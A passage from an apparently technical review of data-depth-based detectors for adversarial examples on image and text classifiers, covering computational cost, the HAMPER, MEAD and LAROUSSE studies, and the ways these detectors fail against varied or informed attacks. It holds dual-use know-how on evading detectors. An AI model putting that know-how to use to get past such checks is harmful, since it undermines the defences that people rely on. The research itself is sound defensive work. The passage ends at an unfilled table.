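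A systematic grid is no better, because the number of directions grows too quickly with dimension. Dyckerhoff, Mozharovskyi and Nagy (2020), in *Approximate computation of projection depths*, calculated that a grid with only four steps per angle has more than a million directions in 11 dimensions and about 270 billion in 20. They also compared eight search methods and found some clearly better than simple random or grid search. One of these, refined random search, searches near the best direction found so far. But such a search depends on the input x, so a detector would have to repeat it for every input.

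*On the quality of randomized approximations of Tukey's depth* (2023) reaches a more favourable result by considering typical points instead of the worst-placed one. In high dimensions, a constant number of random directions is enough to give most points a small approximate depth. This holds for a family of distributions that includes the normal distribution with uncorrelated features of equal variance.

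But a detector has to rank points, which it can't do if they all have nearly the same low depth. Suppose a class has 500 training examples and a new clean input comes from the same distribution. In any given direction, the new input is equally likely to take each of the 501 places in the order, so it has a 1 in 501 chance of lying beyond all the training examples on a given side. With 10,000 directions, this should happen about 20 times, and once is enough to make the approximate Tukey depth zero. Nearly every input, clean or attacked, then correctly gets a depth of zero, so the depth can't be used to tell them apart.

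### The sampling algorithm

Chen and colleagues estimate halfspace-mass depth in two phases. The training phase repeats the following steps K times:

1. Draw a random direction u. To do this, one can draw d numbers from a normal distribution and rescale the resulting vector to length 1.
2. Draw n_s training points at random, without replacement, and project them onto u.
3. Draw a cut point s uniformly from the interval that λ sets around the midpoint of the projections' range.
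4. Store u and s, together with the share of the n_s points that project below s and the share that project at or above it.

To score a new point x, the algorithm projects it onto each stored direction. If the projection is below the cut point, it adds the lower share to a running total, and otherwise it adds the upper share. The depth is the total divided by K.

For example, suppose one direction gives four sampled points the projections −1.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 2.0. The midpoint is 0.4 and the range is 3.2, so with λ = 0.5 the algorithm draws the cut point from the interval between −0.4 and 1.2. If the cut point is 0.9, the algorithm stores 0.75 and 0.25, the shares of sampled points below and above it. A new point that projects to 0.7 then adds 0.75 to its total, and one that projects to 5 adds 0.25.

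When λ is at most 1, each side of every cut contains at least one sampled point. The score must then lie between 1/n_s and 1 − 1/n_s, as Chen and colleagues note for λ = 1. With n_s = 32 the limits are about 0.03 and 0.97, but with n_s = 10 they narrow to 0.1 and 0.9.

Most of the computation is in the projections. Training projects n_s points in d dimensions onto each of K directions, which takes about K × n_s × d multiplications. A query takes about K × d. These counts don't depend on the number of training examples in the class or grow exponentially with d.

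### Operation counts for a typical detector

Colombo and colleagues use K = 10,000 and n_s = 32. With these settings and feature vectors of 768 numbers, a query takes 10,000 × 768, or about 7.7 million, multiplications. The directions take up about 31 MB per class when stored as 32-bit numbers, and the cut points and shares add about 0.1 MB.

For the Mahalanobis distance, a query with a precomputed inverse takes about d² + d multiplications, or 590,000. Fitting it takes longer, because estimating the covariance matrix from n examples takes about n × d² multiplications and inverting it takes roughly another d³. The following table gives approximate costs for a class with 10,000 training examples:

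| | Halfspace-mass depth | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications to fit | 250 million | 6.4 billion |
| Multiplications per query | 7.7 million | 0.59 million |
| Storage | 31 MB | 2.4 MB |

Colombo and colleagues count avoiding the covariance matrix as both a computational and a statistical advantage. The statistical advantage lasts, but the computational one is gone after about 860 queries, because each halfspace-mass query takes about 13 times as much computation as a Mahalanobis distance query.

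Both methods need little computation compared with the network itself. The standard version of the language model BERT has 12 layers and represents each token (a word or part of a word) by 768 numbers. Its layers contain about 85 million weights, each used in one multiplication per token, so a text of 100 tokens needs at least 8.5 billion multiplications. A depth query adds about 0.09% to this, and a Mahalanobis query adds about 0.007%.

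Counting multiplications somewhat understates the depth's overhead when inputs arrive one at a time, because the processor must read all 31 MB of directions for each query. The network's weights take up about 340 MB, so the depth adds about 9% to the data read. The proportion is smaller for inputs processed in batches, because the processor reads the directions once for the whole batch.

Fitting also requires the network to process the training examples, which takes about 85 trillion multiplications for 10,000 texts of 100 tokens each. Even the 6.4 billion needed to fit the Mahalanobis distance add little to this total.

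The number of classes does not affect query time in Colombo and colleagues' detector, which uses only the predicted class. Storage does grow with the number of classes, and separate directions for a thousand classes would take up about 31 GB. But the algorithm draws directions independently of the data, so every class can use the same ones. Each class then needs only its own cut points and shares, which reduces the total for a thousand classes to about 150 MB.

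A detector that scores several layers needs a separate set of projections for each layer. For all 12 layers of BERT, the projections take 92 million multiplications per query, or about 1% of the computation needed to run the network on 100 tokens.

### Sampling error and diluted shifts

Each random halfspace contributes a number between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5. The average of K independent contributions therefore has a standard deviation of at most 0.5/√K, which is 0.005 for K = 10,000. Halving this error requires four times as many halfspaces. The bound is the same in 2 dimensions as in 768, because the estimate is an average and doesn't depend on finding one rare direction.

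A precise score can still change little under an attack. In d dimensions, a shift of length t typically moves a random projection by only about t/√d, and a halfspace's contribution changes only if its cut lies between the old and new projections. As d grows, fewer cuts do, and their effects partly cancel because some raise the depth and others lower it.

Suppose the 768 features are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and an attack moves one feature by 3 from near its mean. With the settings of Colombo and colleagues, only about 290 of the 10,000 cuts lie between the old and new projections, and the depth is expected to fall by about 0.0004. Because the cuts are drawn at random, this change varies by about 0.0007, so the score may rise instead.

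The Mahalanobis distance does not detect this shift reliably either. Its square averages 768 for clean inputs, with a standard deviation of about 39, and the shift adds only about 9. But if the shifted feature had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the same shift would be 30 standard deviations and add about 900. Halfspace-mass depth, which does not rescale the features, would barely change.

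The dilution is weaker when many features move together, away from the centre of the class. If the whole shift of length 3 pointed directly away from the centre, a typical input's depth would fall by almost 0.01, about twenty times the effect of moving the single feature. The detector's performance therefore depends on where attacks move the features, which can be determined only by experiment.

Chen and colleagues recommend a large number of halfspaces for data with many dimensions and for data much longer in some directions than others. More halfspaces reduce the sampling error but cannot increase the expected change in depth.

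### Measured running times

Chen and colleagues also timed the methods in their anomaly-detection comparison, again with 5,000 random halfspaces. These are the total times in seconds, for training and for scoring every point, on five of the nine data sets:

| Data set | Points | Dimensions | Halfspace-mass, all data | Halfspace-mass, n_s = 10 | Sampled Tukey | L2 depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
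| Http | 567,497 | 3 | 55.1 | 57.3 | 54.4 | 7,794.4 |
| Covertype | 286,048 | 10 | 45.7 | 35.3 | 44.5 | 5,251.3 |
| Isolet | 7,797 | 617 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 25.0 | 229.1 |
| Mfeat | 2,000 | 649 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 17.8 |
| Dbworld | 64 | 4,702 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

L2 depth, which depends on the average distance to the data, took 115 times as long as halfspace-mass depth on Covertype and nine times as long on Isolet. Computing it for every point requires the distance between every pair of points, so the running time grows with the square of the number of points. On Dbworld, which has only 64 points, L2 depth was about twenty times faster than halfspace-mass depth.

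These timings do not show which depth is faster in a detector. To score a new input, L2 depth needs only its distances to the n training examples of one class, which take about n × d multiplications. Halfspace-mass depth with 10,000 halfspaces needs fewer multiplications only if the class has more than 10,000 examples. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so L2 depth would need half as many multiplications as halfspace-mass depth. Estimating the average distance from a random sample of the class would reduce that number further. Since L2 depth was at least as accurate on all nine data sets, its running time is a weak argument against it for small classes.

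The running times of sampled Tukey depth and halfspace-mass depth differed by no more than about 1.2 seconds on every data set. Both methods rely on stored random cuts, so their speed comes from sampling and can't be explained by averaging alone.

Averaging makes it possible to use a small subsample for each cut. A share calculated from ten points can be well above or below the true share, but these errors largely cancel out over thousands of cuts. Tukey depth takes a minimum, which would select the cuts whose samples happened to give the lowest shares. Chen and colleagues state that their version of Tukey depth must use the whole data set in training.

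With n_s = 10, training time fell from 11.95 to 0.51 seconds on Isolet and from 15.63 to 0.08 seconds on Covertype. The number of projected points fell much further than the time, by a factor of about 780 on Isolet. Much of the remaining time probably goes into drawing the directions. Training took between 0.07 and 0.08 seconds on all the data sets with ten or fewer dimensions, regardless of their size, and 1.37 seconds on Dbworld, which has 4,702 dimensions.

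Subsampling does not reduce the computation needed for each query. Testing time stayed at 12.9 seconds on Isolet but rose from 37 to 57 seconds on Http, making the subsampled version slower overall there. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to Matlab, which takes longer to compare a list of numbers with a single value when that value is near the list's median. They expect the problem to disappear in other programming languages.

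The Isolet result works out to about 1.7 milliseconds per point for 5,000 halfspaces and 617 dimensions. At the same rate, a query with 10,000 halfspaces and 768 features would take about 4 milliseconds on the 2015 set-up. Current hardware should be faster, particularly because it can process many directions in parallel.

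## Experiments with fixed attacks on images

Much of the evidence on how well depth detectors work on images comes from one group of researchers, based mainly in Paris and Montreal. They published two depth detectors, HAMPER and APPROVED, and MEAD, a stricter way of testing detectors. The results here come from fixed attacks, so they can't show whether a lack of gradients protects a detector, because an attacker who ignores the detector has no use for its gradient.

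### Supervised and unsupervised detectors

A supervised detector learns from both clean and attacked inputs, while an unsupervised one learns only from clean inputs. Marine Picot built both kinds using data depth, according to McGill University's *PhD defence of Marine Picot* (2023).

An unsupervised depth detector relies on the assumption that attacks lower the depth. This assumption would fail for an attack that made features unusually deep, but a supervised detector trained on examples of that attack could learn to treat high depth as suspicious. Supervised training requires defenders to decide in advance which attacks to include.

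### HAMPER

In *A Halfspace-Mass Depth-Based Method for Adversarial Attack Detection*, Picot, Granese and colleagues (2023) present HAMPER (HalfspAce Mass dePth dEtectoR), a supervised detector. They chose halfspace-mass depth partly because it can be computed efficiently in many dimensions. They also argue that it is harder to attack with gradient-based methods because it is not differentiable.

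Picot released the code as *HAMPER*. It has separate parts for computing depths, extracting depth features from a network, and implementing the detector. It supports the image classifiers ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 and the data sets SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

In Picot's sample run, clean images scored 0.979 on average and attacked images 0.015. Raw halfspace-mass depths would rarely be so far apart, because the depth does not approach zero even far from the data. The scores therefore look like the output of a classifier trained on depths that gives clean images values near 1.

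Such a classifier can use combinations of depths that reveal little separately. If an attacker alters a photograph of a cat until the network labels it a dog, the image's features may still lie deep among those of cats in an early layer, but among those of dogs in the last layer. Neither depth is unusual by itself, but clean images seldom combine them. A detector that measured depth in four layers, relative to each of ten classes, would have 40 numbers per image to learn such patterns from.

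The code includes an attack-aware variant and one labelled "ba", an abbreviation Picot does not spell out. The "ba" variant presumably covers the case in which the defender does not know the attack. "Attack-aware" means that the defender knows the attack, so success in this setting is not evidence that the detector works against an attacker who knows about it.

Picot and colleagues tested HAMPER on four data sets and give its gains over the best competing method on three of them:

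| Data set | Gain in AUROC | Reduction in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 13.1% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.6% | 25.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.6% | 49.0% |

The paper's abstract gives these figures as plain percentages, which could mean percentage points or relative changes. The difference is small for AUROC. The best competitor on CIFAR-100 scored at most 77.4% if the 22.6% gain is in percentage points, and at most 81.6% if it is relative.

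The ambiguity matters more for the false positive rate, which Picot and colleagues measure at a detection rate of 95%. If HAMPER's false positive rate on CIFAR-100 is 49 percentage points lower than the competitor's, the competitor rejects at least 49% of clean images, and HAMPER may reject as many as 51%. If it is 49% lower in relative terms, the competitor's rate could be 20% and HAMPER's about 10%. Either way, readers can't tell from the gains alone how many clean images HAMPER rejects.

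### Why a known attack is easy to catch

The sample run tested the attack-aware variant against PGD on CIFAR-10, with an ε of 0.03125 (about 8/255). The detector separated clean and attacked images perfectly, with an AUROC of 100% and a false positive rate of zero.

This is an easy case because the detector was trained and tested on the same kind of attack. PGD tends to change many images' features in similar ways, so the detector only has to recognise those particular changes. Its training does not favour learning what different attacks have in common.

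Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, demonstrate the problem with artificial data. They drew 300 points from each of two overlapping clouds in the plane and trained a small network to tell the clouds apart. They then attacked it in two ways. Cross-entropy attacks, the usual kind, raise the classifier's error and moved points into the other class's region. Gini attacks raise the classifier's uncertainty and moved points towards the boundary between the classes. Finally, they trained a simple detector on clean points and one or both kinds of attack. Its accuracy on clean and attacked points together was as follows:

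| Attacks in training | Tested on cross-entropy attacks | Tested on Gini attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71% | 62% |
| Gini | 63% | 87% |
| Both | 66.3% | 79.8% |

The detector trained on both kinds was more general, but it did worse on each kind than a detector trained on that kind alone. HAMPER's attack-aware result corresponds to the single-kind case, in which training and test attacks match.

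*Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis* makes the same criticism of detectors that learn to separate clean images from known attacks. The detector it proposes uses random projections, as halfspace-mass depth does, but checks whether a network's activations behave consistently across them. It reached AUROCs of 92% to 98%, compared with 30% to 79% for the competing methods.

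### APPROVED and the logit layer

The same group's *A simple unsupervised data depth-based method to detect adversarial images* (2022) describes APPROVED, an unsupervised detector designed for vision transformers. These networks divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. APPROVED measures the depth of the logits, the numbers in the network's last layer, one for each class. The network chooses the class with the highest logit.

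Using the logits shortens the feature vector. A ten-class network has ten logits, so scoring them with 10,000 random halfspaces would take 100,000 multiplications, compared with 7.7 million for 768 features. A shift of a given size also typically moves a random projection about nine times as far in ten dimensions as in 768.

The disadvantage is that the logits leave out most of what the network has computed. If an altered cat image has the same ten logits as an ordinary dog image, a logit-layer detector must give both the same score, even if their features differ completely in earlier layers. A detector that also scores earlier layers could separate them.

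### MEAD and its all-attacks rule

Granese and colleagues argue that testing a detector against one attack at a time overstates its performance. MEAD instead confronts it with many attacks on the same image:

1. Alter each clean test image with every attack in a group.
2. Discard the versions that the classifier still labels correctly.
3. Run the detector on the clean image and on the remaining versions.
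4. Count the attack as detected only if the detector flags every remaining version.

The attacks in a group share a norm, which measures the size of the change to an image, and a limit ε on that size. The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes to all pixels, the L2 norm is the ordinary length of the change, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel. Granese and colleagues used PGD with seven limits under L1 (from 5 to 40), seven under L2 (from 0.125 to 2) and six under L∞ (from 0.0315 to 0.5). They added several other gradient attacks, two attacks that only query the classifier, and a group of attacks that rotate and shift the image.

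The largest of these changes, with an L∞ limit of 0.5, are enough to turn any image into uniform grey. Granese and colleagues found that detectors recognise large changes more easily than small ones, so including the large ones probably makes the average results look better.

They also varied what the attacks try to maximise. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the only other class 0.1. One attack could reverse these probabilities, and another could stop just past the boundary, at 0.49 and 0.51. Four objectives rate the two outcomes as follows:

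| Objective | What it measures | Reversed (0.1, 0.9) | Just past the boundary (0.49, 0.51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log of the correct class's probability | 2.30 | 0.71 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Change from the original probabilities | 1.76 | 0.38 |
| Fisher–Rao distance | Geometric distance from the original probabilities | 1.85 | 0.95 |
| Gini impurity | Uncertainty of the new prediction | 0.09 | 0.29 |

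Only Gini impurity favours the second outcome. It is 1 − √(Σq²), where q runs over the new probabilities, so it is highest when all classes are equally likely. Attacks that maximise it end up in a different region from the others, and a detector may detect attacks in one region but miss those in the other.

### How far earlier detectors fell

Granese and colleagues tested five existing detectors, none of which uses data depth. Three were supervised:

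- NSS uses statistical regularities of natural images.
- KD-BU estimates how densely the training data surround an input's features and how uncertain the network is.
- LID estimates how many dimensions the data have in the neighbourhood of the input.

They trained these three on a single attack, PGD with an L∞ limit of 0.03125. The two unsupervised detectors were feature squeezing and MagNet. Feature squeezing simplifies the image, for instance by smoothing it or reducing the number of colour levels, and checks whether the network's prediction changes (*Pulling Back the Curtain*, 2025). MagNet reconstructs the image with a network trained only on clean images, and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of attack.

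The following false positive rates are for L1 attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with each detector set to catch 95% of attacks:

| Detector | Cross-entropy | Kullback–Leibler | Gini | Fisher–Rao | All must be caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 75.7% | 76.0% | 78.2% | 75.6% | 81.6% |
| KD-BU | 88.6% | 88.4% | 92.3% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| LID | 82.1% | 82.9% | 49.9% | 83.7% | 95.4% |
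| Feature squeezing | 25.1% | 24.9% | 67.6% | 24.6% | 64.8% |
| MagNet | 93.5% | 93.3% | 93.2% | 93.8% | 93.7% |

A detector that rejected inputs at random would have to reject 95% of clean images to catch 95% of individual attacks. MagNet was therefore almost useless here against any objective, and the all-attacks rule could hardly make its results worse.

Feature squeezing rejected about 25% of clean images when attacks used any single objective except Gini impurity. It rejected 65% under MEAD, which combines all four objectives, and 68% under Gini attacks alone, so most of the increase under MEAD comes from a weakness to Gini attacks. LID detected Gini attacks most easily, but it had difficulty with the other three objectives and even more with the combination.

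Feature squeezing did slightly better when it had to catch every successful attack on an image than against Gini attacks alone. This is possible because the two columns cover different images. If the Gini attack on an image fails to fool the classifier, that image is left out of the Gini test. It stays in the combined test if another attack succeeds, and counts in the detector's favour if the detector catches all the successful versions.

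The fall in AUROC also varied between detectors. NSS lost at most 5.3 percentage points and MagNet at most 2.2. For L1 attacks, feature squeezing fell from about 93% on cross-entropy attacks to 75%, and KD-BU fell from 70% to 51%. Averaged over all the groups, including rotations and shifts, the results under MEAD were:

| Detector | Type | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | False positives, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, MNIST | False positives, MNIST |
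|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | Supervised | 71.8% | 66.1% | 90.7% | 29.3% |
| KD-BU | Supervised | 53.0% | 95.2% | 51.5% | 93.9% |
| LID | Supervised | 64.0% | 81.8% | 85.4% | 41.1% |
| Feature squeezing | Unsupervised | 66.4% | 73.6% | 72.8% | 71.3% |
| MagNet | Unsupervised | 64.6% | 69.7% | 93.4% | 29.8% |

Several detectors did much better on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, than on the photographs of CIFAR-10. Even NSS, the best detector on CIFAR-10, would reject two-thirds of clean images at this setting.

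Granese and colleagues point out that supervised detectors, apart from NSS, did about as well as unsupervised ones. They conclude that knowledge of one attack does not carry over well enough to others. They trained on one attack at one size, and their results are good evidence against doing that. The results are weaker evidence against supervision in general, because a defender could train on several objectives and sizes.

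### What the all-attacks rule measures

MEAD gives each attacked image the score of its least suspicious successful version, because a detector that flags that version also flags all the others. This lowers the results even for a detector that handles every attack equally well.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of each of four kinds of attack. Under MEAD, it still catches 90% of images if it misses the same ones every time, but only 0.9⁴, or 66%, if its misses are independent. In the L∞ group with a limit of 0.3125 on CIFAR-10, three algorithms with four objectives each and one further attack could produce 13 versions of an image, and with independent misses the detector would catch all 13 for only 25% of images. Granese and colleagues acknowledge that an attack is more likely to escape in a larger group, and give this as a reason why L∞ attacks were the hardest to detect.

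The meaning of the AUROC changes too. If a detector gave four versions and a clean image independent random scores, all four versions would score as more suspicious than the clean image only one time in five, so its expected AUROC would be 20%, not 50%. KD-BU's AUROC for L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, about 37% when calculated from the averages, therefore does not show that it did worse than guessing.

The rule fits an attacker who can submit one version after another until the detector accepts one, without knowing how the detector works. A system that blocked users after their first rejection would be safer than the MEAD results suggest, because an attacker would have to guess on the first try which attack would pass.

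Granese and colleagues write that MEAD "assumes that the attackers do not know the detection method", and they leave attackers with full knowledge to future work. MEAD can therefore show that a detector is unsafe even against attackers who don't know how it works. A good result would show only that none of the listed attacks got through, and an informed attacker could still search for altered images that those attacks did not produce.

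In the follow-up paper *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection*, Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2023) suggest that combined attacks may do as much damage as adaptive ones while needing much less information. The results so far give little support to this. Average AUROCs on CIFAR-10 were between 53% and 72% under MEAD, whereas Vashagh and Razavi-Far's informed attack reduced the AUROC of a simplified Mahalanobis detector to 0.55%. The comparison is rough because the detectors differ, but MEAD's rule is the harsher of the two and still produced much higher AUROCs.

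### Combining several detectors

The follow-up also proposes a defence. It starts from a set of detectors, each of which gives a probability that an input is adversarial. For each input, it chooses the combined probability q that minimises the largest disagreement with any single detector:

min over q of max over k of D(qₖ ‖ q)

Here qₖ is the verdict of detector k, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solution is a weighted average of the verdicts, with new weights for each input. Because each verdict covers only two possibilities, attacked or clean, the result depends only on the highest and lowest probabilities. If three detectors give an input a 10%, 10% and 90% chance of being adversarial, their simple average is 37%, but this method gives 50%.

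When detectors are combined this way, many that miss an attack can't override one that detects it. They can't override a false alarm either, so the method may also reject more clean inputs. In tests on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the combination consistently did better than individual detectors against simultaneous attacks. It accepts any detector whose output can be read as a probability, so HAMPER's final score would suit it better than a raw depth.

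In *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks*, Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida (2024) state that the main condition for this method to be optimal is that the set of detectors includes at least one that works well against each attack. They also prove an upper limit on the error for a new attack, and this limit increases with the statistical difference between the new attacked inputs and the familiar ones. An attack very different from the known ones may therefore escape all the detectors.

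### Independent evidence and newer detectors

Independent tests of the two depth detectors on images seem scarce. MEAD's tests are not an outside check on the group's work, because all five of its authors also worked on HAMPER. Castellanos and Mozharovskyi cite HAMPER in 2025 as an application of data depth, but they test their own depths on anomaly detection.

Newer detectors focus on avoiding dependence on known attacks. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) calibrates its detector only on clean data. Like APPROVED, it examines the logit layer, but without comparing the logits with those of training examples. It learns up to six small image transformations that barely change the network's predictions on clean images but do change its intermediate features. For a new image, it compares how much each transformation changes the prediction with how much it changes the features, on the assumption that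 predictions for adversarial examples are less stable. It tests the earlier layers separately, by trying to reconstruct each layer's features from later ones. This test cannot work on the logits because no layer follows them.

*Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data Through Nonuniform Impact on Network Layers* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2025) presents a detector based on the observation that attacks affect some layers more than others. Mumcu and Yilmaz report that it works with any deep network, runs fast enough for real-time use and applies to video and audio as well as images. If attacks do affect layers unevenly, a depth detector that scores only one layer could miss changes that are clear in another.

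*Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025) presents a detector that also needs no examples of attacks, adapted from a method for finding defects in industrial products. According to Rojas, most existing detectors fail either on unfamiliar types of attack or when the attacker has white-box access.

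## Experiments on text and on out-of-distribution inputs

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, as a pixel's brightness can, and readers usually notice when a word is misspelled, replaced or removed. Attacks on text therefore try to change the classifier's label while keeping the meaning of the passage. Depth detectors for text use the same kind of feature vectors that HAMPER and related detectors use for images. Researchers have also used depth to find out-of-distribution inputs that aren't meant to deceive the classifier, such as a news story sent to a classifier of film reviews.

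### How LAROUSSE scores a text

Colombo and colleagues call their detector LAROUSSE, a loose acronym of "textual adversarial detector using halfspace-mass depth". It needs no examples of attacks. It computes the halfspace-mass depth of each text's last-layer feature vector among the vectors of training texts with the label predicted for that text, and rejects the text if the depth is too low.

If someone alters a favourable film review until the classifier calls it unfavourable, LAROUSSE measures how typical the altered review is of unfavourable ones. Attacks that search for a successful change usually stop as soon as the label flips, so the feature vector probably ends up just inside the wrong class, where its depth is low. The classifier's confidence should be low there too, but Colombo and colleagues do not include it among the scores they compare.

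One baseline for LAROUSSE is an earlier detector by Yoo and colleagues, which uses the Mahalanobis distance to the predicted class. The two detectors differ only in the score, so comparing them is a fair test of depth against distance. A third detector ignores the classifier and uses the language model GPT-2 to measure how probable the text is, on the assumption that altered text reads unnaturally.

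### The STAKEOUT benchmark

Colombo and colleagues tested the detectors on STAKEOUT, a collection of attacked texts they built from three data sets: SST2 (sentences from film reviews), IMDB (whole film reviews) and ag-news (news items sorted by topic). For each data set, they attacked two classifiers, one built on BERT and one on RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but more training. The classifiers label between 91.9% and 94.7% of clean texts correctly.

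Nine attacks produce the altered texts. Eight come from the software library TextAttack, which offers sixteen, and the ninth is a stricter version of one of those eight. Colombo and colleagues also tried other attacks, but these either crashed or rarely fooled the classifiers. One of the nine, a genetic algorithm, failed on IMDB.

The text experiments split each test set into two parts. One part supplied the clean texts. The texts in the other part were attacked, and only the successful results were kept. The clean and attacked texts therefore never come from the same passage, and some attacked texts may have been unusual before the attack. Ten random seeds gave ten different selections of texts.

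### What the averages show

The following figures are averages over the attacks, data sets and seeds. The false positive rates are for detectors set to catch 90% of attacks.

| Score | Computed from | AUROC, BERT | False positives, BERT | AUROC, RoBERTa | False positives, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 probability | Text | 76.1% | 58.4% | 77.7% | 56.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Last layer | 88.8% | 49.7% | 89.9% | 44.1% |
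| Mahalanobis distance | Logits | 90.1% | 32.3% | 90.0% | 31.9% |
| Halfspace-mass depth | Last layer | 92.0% | 32.1% | 93.4% | 29.0% |
| Halfspace-mass depth | Logits | 91.9% | 35.8% | 92.8% | 32.1% |

On the last layer, halfspace-mass depth gives a false positive rate about 18 percentage points lower than the Mahalanobis distance on BERT and 15 points lower on RoBERTa. But a defender can choose the layer, and the Mahalanobis distance works much better on the logits. Compared with the Mahalanobis distance on the logits, the advantage of depth is only 0.2 points on BERT and 2.9 on RoBERTa.

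Using the logits also removes one of the main arguments for depth, which is that it avoids the difficulty of estimating a large covariance matrix. A classifier with two classes has two logits, so the covariance matrix has only three distinct entries, and the matrix for four news topics has ten.

Depth still leads by two to three points in AUROC, which covers all thresholds. If the two scores do equally well at 90% detection, depth must do better at some other thresholds. These could include the strict ones that reject few clean texts, which many operators would prefer, but the averages do not include detection rates at those thresholds.

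### Results by data set

The averages conceal large differences between data sets. Here are the two best versions, averaged over both networks:

| Data set | AUROC, depth on last layer | False positives, depth on last layer | AUROC, Mahalanobis on logits | False positives, Mahalanobis on logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ag-news | 92.8% | 39.8% | 94.8% | 23.9% |
| IMDB | 96.6% | 14.5% | 94.2% | 18.6% |
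| SST2 | 88.7% | 42.8% | 81.6% | 52.4% |

On news items, depth rejects 16 percentage points more clean text than the Mahalanobis distance. Depth's overall advantage comes mostly from SST2. Without that data set, the Mahalanobis distance on the logits would have a lower average false positive rate than depth, about 21% against 27%. Three data sets are too few to settle which score is better in general.

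The results also depend on which clean texts are chosen. Colombo and colleagues report that, for two of the attacks on IMDB, the false positive rate varied by more than 30 points across seeds. With only one selection of texts, a different method could easily have ranked first.

### Results by attack

The attacks also differ greatly in how easy they are to detect. These are the false positive rates on BERT for depth and distance on the last layer and for GPT-2:

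| Attack | How it alters the text | Depth | Mahalanobis | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruthi | Common typing errors | 68.9% | 67.0% | 74.2% |
| IGA | Word swaps, chosen by a genetic algorithm | 60.9% | 72.0% | 53.5% |
| DeepWordBug | Character changes | 48.8% | 60.0% | 38.8% |
| Kuleshov | Swaps for words with similar embeddings | 47.0% | 67.4% | 65.1% |
| TextBugger | Character changes | 32.7% | 51.3% | 46.7% |
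| PWWS | Synonyms from a dictionary | 28.6% | 44.3% | 53.7% |
| BAE | Words proposed by a language model | 22.9% | 39.3% | 73.0% |
| TextFooler | Swaps for words with similar embeddings | 18.3% | 34.9% | 48.6% |
| Adjusted TextFooler | The same, with stricter limits | 7.9% | 27.3% | 70.3% |

GPT-2 has by far the worst average, but it does better than depth on IGA and DeepWordBug. Garbled words are improbable regardless of how the classifier responds to them. BAE is the opposite case because a language model proposes its replacements, so GPT-2 assigns the resulting text a higher probability. Colombo and colleagues suggest combining different kinds of score for this reason.

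They conclude that changes to words are harder to detect than changes to characters, but their results on BERT suggest otherwise. The depth detector's false positive rate averages 50% on the three attacks that work on characters and 31% on the six that replace words.

The nine rates for depth in this table average 37%, which doesn't match the same detector's overall average of 32.1% on BERT. The missing IMDB results for the genetic algorithm would account for about one point of the gap. If the higher figure is right, depth may well have rejected more clean text on BERT than the Mahalanobis distance on the logits did.

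### What a 30% false alarm rate means in use

Suppose a website classifies 10,000 reviews a day and 100 of them are attacks. At its average false-positive rate for RoBERTa, LAROUSSE would catch 90 attacks and reject about 2,870 genuine reviews. Only 3% of the rejected reviews would be attacks. The classifier mislabels about 6% of clean texts, so LAROUSSE would reject about five times as many genuine reviews as the classifier gets wrong.

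Even this calculation favors the detector, because the benchmark sets a separate threshold for each combination of attack, data set and seed, so that the detector catches exactly 90% of that attack. A website would have to choose one threshold without knowing which attack was coming. To catch at least 90% of each of the nine attacks on BERT, it would need a threshold suited to the typing errors of the Pruthi attack, and would reject at least 69% of clean texts on average.

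Colombo and colleagues acknowledge that LAROUSSE's false positive rate could be lower. A system could send the texts that LAROUSSE rejects to a slower check instead of discarding them, and about 70% of clean texts would then skip that check. This might be worthwhile where attacks are common or do serious harm.

### None of the nine attacks needs a gradient

STAKEOUT can't be used to test whether the lack of a gradient protects LAROUSSE, because the searches in its attacks need only the classifier's outputs. As Colombo and colleagues describe the nine attacks, all of them propose changes to words or characters and search for a combination that changes the label. The search may be greedy, taking the best single change at each step, or it may use a genetic algorithm, which combines promising candidates. Colombo and colleagues report an average of about 800 queries per attack.

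Like the fixed attacks on images, these attacks do not use the detector. They never use the gradient of the Mahalanobis distance, so depth's lead over that distance in STAKEOUT must come from how well each score separates the altered texts from clean ones.

Attacks on text can use gradients. HotFlip, which the paper cites among character-level attacks, uses the classifier's gradient to estimate which replacement will raise the error most. Adding such an attack to the benchmark would test the claim that a lack of gradients protects the detector only if the attack's objective included the depth. Colombo and colleagues call attacking LAROUSSE a challenging question and leave it to future work.

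### TRUSTED and the average of all layers

The same group had already used a depth score to find out-of-distribution text. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (Colombo, Gomes and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector called TRUSTED. It uses integrated rank-weighted depth instead of halfspace-mass depth, and it uses every layer of the network, whereas LAROUSSE uses only the last.

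For BERT, TRUSTED averages the vectors from all 12 layers into one vector of 768 numbers, then measures that vector's depth among the averaged vectors of training texts with the same predicted label. Concatenating the vectors would preserve more information but produce a vector of 9,216 numbers.

Colombo and colleagues trained classifiers on four data sets: SST2, IMDB, a collection of newsgroup posts, and TREC, which sorts questions by type. For each classifier, the unfamiliar inputs came from the other three data sets and from further collections such as image captions and translated news. They used BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller model called DistilBERT, and saved each at several stages of training. These are the averages, with the false positive rate at 95% detection:

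| Score | Computed from | AUROC | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
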